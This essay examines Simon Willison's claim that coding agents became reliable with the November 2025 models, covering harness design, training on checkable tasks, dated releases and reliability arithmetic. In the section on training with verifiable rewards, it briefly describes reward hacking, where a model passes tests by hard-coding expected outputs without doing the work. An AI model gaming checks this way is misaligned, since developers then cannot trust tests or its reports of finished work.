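# Simon Willison's claim that November 2025 was the turning point for AI coding agents

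## Coding agents and the models of 2025

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools such as a command line to write code, run it, read the result and try again in a loop. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In April 2026 the software developer Simon Willison argued in a podcast interview, Lenny's Newsletter's *An AI state of the union* (2026), that these tools crossed a threshold in November 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The claim is about whether a developer can hand a job to an agent and expect working software back.

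Willison co-created Django, a framework for building websites, and created Datasette, an open-source tool for exploring and publishing data. He has kept a blog since 2002 and now writes there about language models, coding agents and AI security. He says in *About me* that AI companies often give him early access to new models and free credits, and that OpenAI once paid him for his time at a GPT-5 preview. He says he has accepted no other payments from companies that sell language models.

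### One bug fix, step by step

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open files or start programs by itself, and it keeps no memory between requests. Willison's *How coding agents work* describes a coding agent as a harness around a model. The harness is ordinary software that gives the model tools, files and instructions. It carries out the actions specified in the model's output and resends the conversation to the model at every turn.

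For example, an online shop might charge the wrong total when a customer enters two discount codes. The shop's developer starts a coding agent in the folder that holds the code, describes the fault in a sentence and asks for a fix. The harness combines that sentence with a list of available tools and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that can run to hundreds of lines and that the user normally never sees. It then sends everything to the model as one piece of text.

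The model's first output is a tool call, a line in an agreed format that requests a search of the files for the word "discount". The harness picks the request out of the text, runs the search and adds the results to the conversation. The model's next output is a request to open the file that calculates prices. Once the file's contents are in its input, the model generates an edit that applies the second discount to the already reduced price. The next tool call runs the shop's tests, short programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. One test fails because the code returns 40.4919 instead of 40.49 for an item at 49.99 with two discounts of 10%. The harness adds this error message to the conversation, the model generates a second edit that rounds the total to whole cents, and the tests run again and pass. The next output is a short summary with no tool call, so the loop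 ends. The developer can then review the changed lines.

With a chat window, the developer does the harness's work by hand, finding the right file, pasting in its contents, copying the suggested code back, running the tests and returning with the error message. The same model might well produce the same two edits, but the developer has to discover that the first was incomplete, and a developer in a hurry may not run the tests at all. In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison treats the ability to run code as the defining feature of these tools, because code that nobody has run is of limited value. He has come to define an agent, at least for language models, as software that can "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

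### Model and harness

The tools that OpenAI added with GPT-5.1 show this division of labour. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) describes a shell tool with which the model proposes commands, and the developer's software runs them and returns the output. A second tool handles file edits in the same way. Because the model doesn't execute commands or edits itself, the harness determines what an agent may do, such as whether it can reach the internet or write outside one folder.

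Willison says a simple harness takes only a few dozen lines of code, but a good one takes much more work. One difficulty is handling long jobs. The harness resends the conversation at every turn, so a long job grows more expensive and eventually reaches the context window, the limit on how much text a model can process at once. Many harnesses deal with this by compaction, replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic listed other problems in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* in September 2025, when it began offering the machinery behind Claude Code to other developers, including memory across long tasks, the balance between autonomy and user permission, and the coordination of several agents on one goal.

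Product names blur the distinction between harness and model. Claude Code is a harness, and Claude Opus 4.5 is a model that can run in it. "Codex" is the name of OpenAI's harness but also appears in the names of models, such as GPT-5.1-Codex, that OpenAI tuned for work inside that harness. The two can't always be separated in practice, either. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) says that OpenAI trained that model to keep working across repeated compactions, and that its training included tasks meant to make it a better collaborator in the Codex command-line program. OpenAI recommends the Codex models only for coding in Codex or something similar. Anthropic upgraded Claude Code's planning feature on the day it released Opus 4.5. When a developer reports that "the agent" got better in November 2025, the cause may be the model, the harness or the fit between them.

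### Reasoning models and training on checkable tasks

A reasoning model generates text that works through a problem before it gives its answer. In Willison's account, the first was OpenAI's o1, from late 2024. Anthropic released its first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. By then, Willison (2025) wrote in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, there were rivals from OpenAI, xAI, Google, DeepSeek and Qwen, and Mistral and Meta's Llama were the only big model families without one. The extra text takes time and costs money, so developers can usually control how much the model generates. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* describes a limit that developers can set as high as 128,000 tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1 to adjust the amount itself. GPT-5.1 answered a request for a simple command in about two seconds, compared with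 ten for GPT-5.

Reasoning helps particularly with debugging. The line where a program crashes is often far from the mistake that caused the crash, so finding the mistake requires tracing back through the chain of function calls. A model that can reason between tool calls can open each file along that chain and revise its diagnosis when the code does not fit it.

Companies have trained such models largely by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward when an automatic check passes. A common version works as follows. The model makes several attempts at one task, say eight attempts at repairing a faulty function. A script runs the function's tests on each attempt and assigns a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. If three attempts succeed, the average reward is 3/8. The training procedure then compares every attempt with that average:

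- a successful attempt scores 1 − 3/8 = 5/8, and the procedure makes the choices in it more probable;
- a failed attempt scores 0 − 3/8 = −3/8, and the procedure makes the choices in it less probable.

The procedure does not require examples of correct repairs. Over many tasks, it strengthens behaviors that tend to lead to a passed check, which can include reasoning for longer and rereading the error message. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, each reward equals the average and the model does not change. The company therefore needs a steady supply of tasks that its current model can solve only some of the time.

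Code meets these requirements unusually well. Tests take little computing power to run, many existing programs come with them, and a project's history contains thousands of real faults and their fixes. In the podcast interview, Willison called code "obviously right or wrong" and contrasted it with an essay or a lawsuit, whose quality is much harder to judge. Training also resembles the later job, because an agent can practise thousands of times the same cycle of editing and testing that it uses to fix the discount fault.

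"Obviously" is a little strong, and Willison himself allowed for hidden bugs. A test covers only what its author thought of. The repaired shop may still calculate refunds wrongly if no test checks refunds, and a program can pass every test while being insecure or unreadable. A model may even learn to pass the tests without doing the work, for example by writing the expected number straight into the code. Researchers call this reward hacking. Automatic checks can also reject good work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a customer service test in which the model had to handle a passenger who wanted to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's rules forbade. The expected answer was a refusal. Opus 4.5 found that the rules allowed an upgrade to another cabin, after which the passenger could change the flight, and the automatic grader counted this as a failure.

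It is less clear how much this training contributed to the November models. Willison says that Anthropic and OpenAI concentrated their training on code throughout 2025. The companies' own statements support this but give less detail. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said that it had put somewhat less weight on competition problems in mathematics and programming and more on the tasks businesses have. OpenAI said that it had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on real software engineering work, such as reviewing code and creating pull requests (proposed changes to a code base that a maintainer reviews and accepts or rejects), but its announcement did not explain how it scored the model's attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) adds that the model's predecessors had the same kind of training. The method was therefore in use before November, and a sudden change in that month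 would need some further explanation.

### The releases from February to December 2025

The dates below come from the companies' own pages, including Anthropic's *Release notes*, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) and *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), and Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025).

| Date in 2025 | Release | Company | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
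| 24 February | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code | Anthropic | A reasoning model, and a harness in limited preview |
| 29 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | A model; the parts of Claude Code became available to other developers |
| 12 November | GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | A model in ChatGPT, open to developers' own software a day later |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | A model in preview, with a new coding product, Antigravity |
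| 19 November | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | A model for long coding jobs inside Codex |
| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | A model, with upgrades to Claude Code |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | A model for professional work and long-running agents |

Three companies released four major models within twelve days, so a developer who tried a coding agent again over the December holidays saw the effects of several launches at once. Claude Code was nine months old by then, so people who noticed a change in it that winter were mostly using a familiar harness with a new model.

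OpenAI released several models under the GPT-5.1 name in November 2025. Its announcement on 12 November was mainly about ChatGPT and promised a warmer tone and better instruction-following. The next day, OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1-Codex and a smaller Codex model, and on 19 November it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A year later, in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) credited the whole group with making Codex reliably useful for many of his tasks. In a note of 4 January 2026, included in *15 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”*, he had paired Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.2 and placed both in November, although GPT-5.2 came out in December.

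All of these models are now far behind the frontier. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked second of 142 models at its release and now ranks 77th of 241, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* page. In late November 2026, Willison counted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that set the standard for the frontier, and thought Google's Gemini 4 Neon might belong with them.

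## What Willison said and how the claim developed

The podcast's host, Lenny Rachitsky, asked Willison what had happened in November 2025 and what was now possible. Willison replied that a year of training on code had led to GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the transcript from Lenny's Newsletter, he called them "incrementally better than the previous models" but said they had crossed a threshold. With earlier models, a developer could get an agent to write code and "most of the time it would mostly work", but had to pay very close attention. With the new models, "almost all of the time it does what you told it to do".

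The claim has four premises:

1. Earlier coding agents mostly worked, but needed close attention.
2. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were incrementally better than the models before them.
3. With these models, agents almost always did what developers told them to do.
4. This changed software engineering.

Willison is describing a threshold crossing, a gradual improvement that makes a tool worth using for a job where it previously wasn't. His claim does not require a trend break, which is a lasting change in how fast a measured ability improves, and the word "incrementally" suggests that he did not have one in mind.

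Willison gave no success rates, and his comparison is not quite fair because he judged the older agents by whether their code worked and the newer ones by whether they followed instructions. An agent told to add a refund button may add it but write code that refunds the wrong amount.

As an example of the change, Willison said that a developer can now ask an agent for a Mac application and get something better than "a buggy pile of rubbish". In the conversation he added that this would still take "some back and forth". *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (Willison, 2026) omits that remark from its edited version of the answer, which makes the claim on his blog slightly stronger than the one on the podcast.

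In both versions, he also acknowledged that some of the code agents produce does not work. He said he can produce 10,000 lines of code in a day "and most of it works", and asked how developers can get all of it to work. The developer also has to describe the job well enough, and he found that using agents well took all of his 25 years of experience. He said he can now finish a library in an hour, complete with tests and documentation, but does not trust it until he has used it. He saw developers who stop reading the code altogether as working on the next barrier. The April claim does not imply that review had become unnecessary.

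Willison said the change came in November but the profession reacted later. He said engineers tried the new models over the December holidays, and many of them "woke up in January and February" to what the agents could do. Readers can check this sequence against his own posts, because he was writing about these tools almost every day.

### October and November 2025

A month before the November releases, Willison was already using coding agents heavily. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) described running several at once. He had doubted this would help, since he has to review the code and can only review so fast. By 5 October he had found enough suitable work: research questions, small maintenance jobs such as fixing warnings, and larger changes he had specified in detail. He listed Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5-Codex among his "daily drivers".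 He had also already noticed a threshold before the one he identified in November, writing that models had become good enough to run such tools effectively only "in the past few months" and crediting Claude 4 and GPT-5 in particular.

In his newsletter for October, Willison wrote that he had "finally moved beyond using coding agents" for smaller tasks that month and begun giving them large pieces of work on his main projects. The biggest was a redesign of the permissions system in Datasette, his data publishing tool. Claude Code wrote most of the code under his supervision, in more than 100 commits (saved sets of changes). He usually had one main agent that he was "watching closely" and perhaps another fixing a minor annoyance.

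This is good evidence for the premise about earlier agents. They could do substantial work on a mature program, but an experienced developer still thought they needed watching. It also makes them look rather more useful than some of his later accounts do.

In his first posts on the OpenAI models, Willison did not mention or hint at a turning point. On 13 November he went through GPT-5.1's new settings and tried his joke benchmark, a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, and thought the results were worse than GPT-5's. Six days later he covered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with benchmark scores, a passage on compaction and more pelicans. He did not describe a programming job done with either model. Both posts now carry his blog's "november-2025-inflection" tag, which he presumably added afterwards.

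In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) described testing the model on real work during a weekend of early access. He used it on sqlite-utils, his open-source tool for working with SQLite databases, to prepare a new alpha release with several large refactorings, changes that reorganise code without altering what it does. Over two days Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, did most of the work across 20 commits, which changed 39 files, adding 2,022 lines and deleting 1,173.

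Willison's preview access to Opus 4.5 expired at 8pm on the Sunday, with a few issues still open. He returned to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest and noticed no loss of speed. He called Opus 4.5 "clearly an excellent new model", but could not say with confidence that his tasks had revealed a meaningful difference between the two.

The episode is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the November claim, because it is the only direct comparison of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 that Willison described at the time, and he made it the evening before the release. But it is a weak test. Sonnet 4.5 took over when only a few issues remained, and it worked in code that Opus 4.5 had just reorganised. Willison was also supervising, and by his own account in October the speed of his reviewing limited how fast he worked, so a better model could have made fewer mistakes without making him noticeably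 faster. Still, if Sonnet 4.5 had needed constant correction and Opus 4.5 hardly any, he had a good chance to notice the difference that evening.

Willison partly blamed his own choice of tasks. He used to keep a collection of problems that the best models could not quite solve, but models had solved them one by one and he had not found replacements. He wanted AI companies to publish prompts that failed on Sonnet 4.5 and succeeded on Opus 4.5, and said such examples would excite him more than a benchmark gain of a few percentage points.

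A week later, he was still treating November mainly as a competition between companies. On 1 December, Willison (2025) listed the contents of his November newsletter. The first item was that the best coding model had changed hands four times, and none of the headings mentioned a turning point.

### The December projects

Willison's tone changed when he tried a different sort of task. In *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, Willison (2025) described an experiment he had started out of curiosity on 14 December. JustHTML is an HTML parser, a program that turns the text of a web page into a structured tree. HTML parsers are hard to write because many web pages are malformed, and the HTML5 standard specifies exactly how to handle them. The developer Emil Stenström had built JustHTML in Python with coding agents over a couple of months. Willison wanted a JavaScript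 version with as little effort as possible.

Willison gave Codex the Python code and a public collection of tests for HTML parsers. He first asked for a written specification, reviewed it, and then asked for an early version that could handle one simple, valid page. Once that seemed to work, he had the agent set up an automatic check on every commit. Then he typed "OK do the rest, commit and push often" and went out with his family to buy a Christmas tree, following the commits on his phone. The agent stopped at 6:35pm, when he reached the usage limit of his $20-a-month subscription. He told it to keep going at 7:14pm, and at 9:30pm it reported that it had finished.

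The agent produced 9,000 lines of JavaScript in 43 commits. Willison said the code passed 9,200 tests, though the figures in the agent's closing message add up to 8,892 passed and 13 skipped. He used eight prompts, including requests for a demonstration page and documentation. The job would have cost about $29 at OpenAI's prices for outside developers, but his subscription covered it.

Willison concluded that the best models could carry out complex jobs lasting several hours "with hundreds of tool calls and minimal supervision". He had not tried Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, but saw no reason to think they would have failed. He said that a developer who can reduce a problem to a robust test suite can let an agent loop until the tests pass. This job came with thousands of tests and a finished program to translate, which is about as favourable as programming conditions get. He left some questions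 open, including whether anyone should trust such code in production.

The port shows that an agent could work almost unattended for an afternoon in mid-December. Willison did not give the same job to an older model, so the port does not show that an agent would have failed in October. The agent succeeded using GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only three days before he began.

He then tried something similar with Opus 4.5, working entirely from his iPhone. He had Claude Code port MicroQuickJS, a small JavaScript engine by Fabrice Bellard, from C to Python. In *2025*, his annual review of language models, Willison (2025) wrote that the port "mostly worked". He would trust it to run JavaScript he had written himself, but not yet code from strangers. By May he was calling the port buggy, slow and insecure, and he had quietly retired quite a few other projects from that holiday.

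The annual review, dated 31 December, is the earliest of these posts to describe a lasting change in his own habits. Until November, he wrote, the code he produced on his phone was less significant than the code from his laptop, which he fully reviewed and tested for production use. "In the past month" he had become confident enough in Opus 4.5 to give it much more complex tasks from his phone, including code meant for his serious projects. He still treated the release of Claude Code in February, rather than the change in November, as the event of the year.

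### Six versions of the claim in 2026

In a short note on 4 January, Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 felt like "an inflection point". He returned to the idea in February, in a post about StrongDM, a security company experimenting with software that no human writes or reviews. By then he had seen many other developers make the same observation.

That month he also gave a talk at a conference for social scientists with the subtitle "It's all changed since November!" He ended it by revealing that he had presented it with a Mac application built the night before (Willison, 2026, *I vibe coded my dream macOS presentation app*). He made the app in about 45 minutes by vibe coding, which means having an AI build software without looking at the code. It was written in Swift, a language he does not know. The app may well be the source of his example on the podcast six weeks later.

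The app also shows that an agent can follow instructions and still produce flawed software. Willison had asked for a way to change slides from his phone, and the agent built a small web server that did so. When he finally read the code, he found that the server was open to a known type of attack, in which a malicious web page sends commands through a visitor's browser. He did not mind, because the worst outcome was an unwanted change of slide, but the same flaw would be serious in a banking app.

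After the podcast, Willison gave a five-minute talk at PyCon, the main conference for Python programmers, and published it with notes in May as *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026). He made the claim again in a September keynote, recorded in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026), and in his retrospective on the anniversary of Opus 4.5's release.

| Date in 2026 | Occasion | Models he credited | Change he described |
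|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Blog note | GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 | Many "much harder coding problems open up" |
| February | Post on StrongDM | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Agents follow instructions and take on complex tasks more reliably |
| 2 April | Podcast | GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 | From mostly working under close attention to almost always doing as told |
| May | PyCon talk | The models behind Codex and Claude Code | From "often-work to mostly-work" |
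| 25 September | Keynote | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 | From "often make mistakes" to reliable enough for daily use |
| 24 November | Retrospective | Opus 4.5 and the GPT-5.1 models | The default result became "generally the right thing" |

In January, Willison said agents could now solve problems that had previously been too hard for them. By April he was talking mainly about how reliably they did whatever the developer asked. Reliability and the ability to solve harder problems often improve together, but an agent can become more reliable on routine jobs without managing harder ones, so a test of one does not necessarily test the other.

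Willison also changed how he used the phrase "mostly work". On the podcast it described the agents before November, but at PyCon, seven weeks later, he used "mostly-work" for the agents after November. The boldest version, on the episode page from Lenny's Newsletter, is that agents went from "mostly works" to "actually works". Willison's PyCon wording, from May, fits better with his remark that most of his 10,000 lines a day worked. In every version, the developer has less correcting to do. At PyCon he described this as no longer spending most of one's time fixing an agent's "stupid mistakes".

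He also became more open about the delay in recognizing the change. In May he said it "took a little while for this to become clear", and in September he recalled that developers had begun to realize it over the holidays. This matches his posts from the time.

### GPT-5.2 was a December model

In his January note, Willison dated GPT-5.2 to November, but OpenAI did not announce it until 11 December. He repeated the error in his StrongDM post. On the podcast he named GPT-5.1 instead, although the episode page still links to the January note.

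Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, repeated the mistake in *November Inflection* (2026), stating that OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in November. He quoted Willison's January sentence in the same note, so he probably took the date from there. His agreement therefore adds no evidence for the month. Fowler gave more weight to the combination of Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, which did date from November.

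Replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1 corrected an eleven-day error in the dates, but it credited a model for which Willison's writing from the time offers much less support. He used GPT-5.2 for the JustHTML port, the job he described in detail, and his November notes on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report no comparable experience. He may have found GPT-5.1 reliable in work that he did not write up, and in the retrospective he says that the GPT-5.1 models had a similar effect on Codex. What he published in 2025, though, places the change between the release of Opus 4.5 in late November and his work with GPT-5.2 in mid-December.

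### Hindsight or harder tasks

The retrospective contains a second error, which affects how large the change appears. Willison wrote that before Opus 4.5 he "hadn't been using Claude Code as a daily driver", because he had to correct it too often for it to clearly speed him up. But in October 2025 he had described a group of tools that included Claude Code as "daily drivers". In his newsletter for that month, he said he was mainly using Claude Code, on a $100-a-month plan that he had started paying for when a free one ran out. In the annual review he wrote that he had used the web version almost daily since its launch in October.

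One explanation is that hindsight changed Willison's memory. By November 2026 he had been describing the inflection point for almost eleven months, and that account is neater if the tool was not much use beforehand. The sqlite-utils weekend fits this explanation, since he used both models and could not confidently tell them apart. The retrospective fits it too. In it, Willison quoted the statement in Anthropic's launch announcement that tasks "near-impossible for Sonnet 4.5" were now within reach, and judged that this had held up. He gave no example of such a task, although he had asked for a prompt of exactly that kind a year earlier.

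The other explanation is that the difference was real but showed only on harder tasks, which he tried later. On the day of the release, he had said that his tasks might be too easy to separate the models. Within three weeks he was delegating the port of a whole library, and by the end of December he was sending serious work to Opus 4.5 from his phone. He described his growing confidence at the time, so it can't be the product of a memory reshaped during 2026. The January note's emphasis on harder problems follows directly from those weeks.

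However, translating a parser that comes with thousands of tests is not obviously harder than redesigning the permissions of a mature program, as he did with Sonnet 4.5 in October. The clearer difference is that he watched his main agent closely in October but left one running in December while he decorated a tree. A model that needs less watching would make little difference to a developer who keeps watching it, which may be why the sqlite-utils weekend revealed so little.

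The second explanation therefore accounts better for the change in how Willison worked, while hindsight probably explains his account of what came before. He was already using Claude Code daily in October, including for large jobs, so the change was smaller than the retrospective suggests. His posts don't show how much of it came from the models, because he began to trust agents with less supervision in the same weeks that he began giving them jobs with excellent tests, and he never ran those jobs on Sonnet 4.5.

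## How a small improvement can cross a threshold

In Willison's account, two models that were only incrementally better than their predecessors changed how he worked. That looks contradictory if an inflection point has to be a sudden improvement, but people use the term for at least four different things:

- In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve changes the direction in which it bends. On an S-shaped curve it is the steepest point, after which growth slows.
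- A jump in ability is an improvement from one model to the next that is far larger than the usual step.
- A trend break changes the pace of improvement, as when an ability that used to double every eight months starts to double every four.
- A threshold crossing makes a tool worth using for a new job, however small the improvement.

An agent can cross a threshold while improving at a steady rate. Suppose it completes 60% of a developer's routine jobs in January and gains two percentage points every month. Suppose also that delegating these jobs saves time only if the agent succeeds at least 71% of the time. The developer does every job by hand through June, when the agent reaches 70%, and delegates all of them in July, when it reaches 72%. A larger improvement may change nothing if it stays below the threshold. If the agent had jumped from 20% to 50% in one month, the developer would still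 have done the jobs by hand.

Willison wrote in his January note that models sometimes improve "in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". On the page that collects his posts on the subject, he says that the November models noticeably increased the "utility" of coding agents. In *Real AI inflection points alter system architecture*, a response to one of Willison's talks, the developer Andrew O'Shei (2026) proposes a similar but stricter test. He says an inflection point comes when a capability is dependable enough for developers to discard "defensive scaffolding", and that such moments are rare.

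Willison could therefore be right even if a benchmark chart showed no change in trend in November 2025. If developers had kept checking and correcting agents as much as before, that would count against his claim.

### Fifty steps in a row

A coding job takes many steps, such as finding a file, editing it and reading a test result. Suppose a job has 50 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failed step ruins the job. The chance of finishing the job is then p^50.

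| Success per step | Success on a 50-step job | Length of job with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 78% | 138 steps |
| 99.8% | 90% | 346 steps |

An improvement from 99% to 99.5% per step would barely show in a test of single steps, but it raises the share of 50-step jobs an agent finishes from 61% to 78%. Much larger gains can still be useless when the agent is less reliable. Improving from 90% to 95% per step takes it from finishing almost no 50-step jobs to finishing 8%.

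The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If each step succeeds with probability p, and a job of H steps should succeed with probability s, then p^H = s, so H = ln(s)/ln(p). When p is close to 1, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of job an agent can manage. Job length can therefore grow steadily even as the gains per step shrink, and tests made up of short tasks can make progress appear to be slowing.

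The formula also connects Willison's January emphasis on harder problems with his April emphasis on reliability. If harder problems are mostly longer ones, a small improvement per step both makes agents more reliable and lets them solve harder problems.

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had measured how agents' success falls as tasks get longer, using the time a human needs as the measure of length. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each human-minute of a task, provided it has not failed already. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample. If h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success on a task of length t is

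S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h).

METR calls h the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which S(t) = 0.8. Taking logarithms gives t/h = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322, so an agent should be 80% reliable only on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.322, given the noise in the data.

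Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 99% horizon is only about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or roughly four minutes for an agent whose 50% horizon is five hours. If "almost all of the time" meant 99%, Willison's description would apply only to very short tasks or to agents with very long horizons.

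### Errors that agents repair and errors that spread

Both calculations treat every mistake as fatal. In the discount example, though, the agent's first edit was wrong and the job still succeeded.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of repair with a simple model. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing an existing error, about 60% are clean. The agent makes new errors at the same rate in both cases, so a model can become far more useful just by getting better at repairing its errors.

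Records of real runs suggest that an agent's success depends heavily on recovering from errors. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 attempts at command-line tasks by seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Of the successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error. Signs of trouble, such as error messages, appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs. The agent responded to at least one of these signs while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs. A model that responded to error messages slightly more often might therefore finish many more jobs, although part of the difference may arise because easier tasks produce clearer messages.

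Errors can also lead to further errors. Sinha and colleagues demonstrated this with a task that required almost no skill. They gave language models a list of common words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. The researchers then inserted mistakes into the earlier answers in the conversation. The more they inserted, the more new mistakes the models made, and larger models were no less susceptible.

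Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But a running total is much simpler than a code base, where a wrong edit stays in the files and later steps build on it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Some of that difference may arise because agents make many mistakes on hard tasks anyway. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. Software agents often recovered from errors they had not noticed themselves, because tests and error messages exposed the problems.

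If agents repair errors, their chance of failing at each moment might fall as a task goes on. Gus Hamilton (2026) tested this on METR's results by adding a parameter k to Ord's model. The chance of failing is constant when k is 1 and falls over time when k is lower. Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the correction in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon becomes 0.322^(1/k). When k is 0.6, this is 0.15, compared with 0.322 in Ord's first model, so agents are less reliable on short tasks than that model implied.

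The data are weak evidence about very high reliability. Hamilton's curve fits them about as well as METR's own, but Ord points out that it gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce a falling hazard curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of each. Its average success is 55% on one-hour tasks and 38% on two-hour tasks. If the hazard were constant across the whole test, the second figure would be the square of the first, or 30%. The higher figure makes the hazard appear to fall, although it is constant for each kind of task.

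Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that METR's curves cannot separate these explanations and analyzed repeated runs of the same tasks instead. The runs gave no evidence that the hazard falls. In the older of two METR data sets, they suggested that it rises for five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That result depends on assumptions the data can't test, and in the newer data set it depends on how METR obtained the human times.

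Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs ended the same way every time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An agent's failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, and developers can learn to recognise some of them.

### The cost of supervision

Success rates affect behaviour through the time they save. As an illustration, suppose a developer can do a job by hand in 60 minutes. Prompting an agent and checking its work closely takes 40 minutes, and repairing a failure takes another 70, since the developer first has to understand unfamiliar code. If the agent succeeds with probability s, the average cost of delegation is

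40 + 70(1 − s) minutes.

At 60% success this comes to 68 minutes, and the developer is better off working by hand. At 80% it comes to 54 minutes. The break-even point is 71%, which is the threshold in the straight-line example. On a 50-step job, the overall success rate rises from 60% to 80% if the success rate of each step improves by only about half a percentage point.

A developer may also trust the agent more, and check its work less, once it succeeds 80% of the time. If prompting and checking now take 20 minutes instead of 40, the total time falls to 34 minutes, half of what it was at the start. Of the 34 minutes saved, 14 come from the agent's higher success rate and 20 from the reduced checking.

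This makes a sharp change in behaviour likely. A developer who chooses whichever method takes less work switches completely at the break-even point, even though the two methods take almost the same amount of work there. The developer then relaxes within a few days and saves work by checking less. Willison's move from watching closely in October to leaving the port largely unattended in December fits this pattern.

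People can have less work to check even if the success rate hardly changes. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% overall reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the work with one system and 29.6% with the other.

A developer can also cross the threshold without a new model. Suppose an agent fails 40 jobs out of 100, and the developer learns to recognise half of those 40 in advance and does them by hand. The agent then succeeds on 60 of the remaining 80, which raises its success rate from 60% to 75% and makes delegating those jobs worthwhile. A developer who has just learned to do this may well credit the latest model for the improvement.

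The figure of 34 minutes assumes that a quick check catches every failure. More realistically, suppose close checking misses one failure in ten, quick checking misses half, and each missed fault costs 240 minutes when it surfaces later. The average costs in minutes are then:

| Way of working | Agent succeeds 60% of the time | Agent succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 60 | 60 |
| Delegate and check closely | 75 | 57 |
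| Delegate and check quickly | 82 | 51 |

The method that takes the least time overall changes from working by hand to delegating with a quick check, so the developer has little reason to adopt close checking in between. But 10 jobs in 100 now contain a hidden fault, compared with 2 under close checking. If a missed fault added more than 320 minutes of work, quick checking would no longer save time over close checking.

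A developer notices the time spent on prompting, checking and repairs straight away, but the time lost to a missed fault may come months later or fall on someone else. With quick checking and a 60% success rate, a job therefore seems to take only 34 minutes, when it really takes 82 once missed faults are counted. A developer could report crossing the threshold when only the amount of checking had changed.

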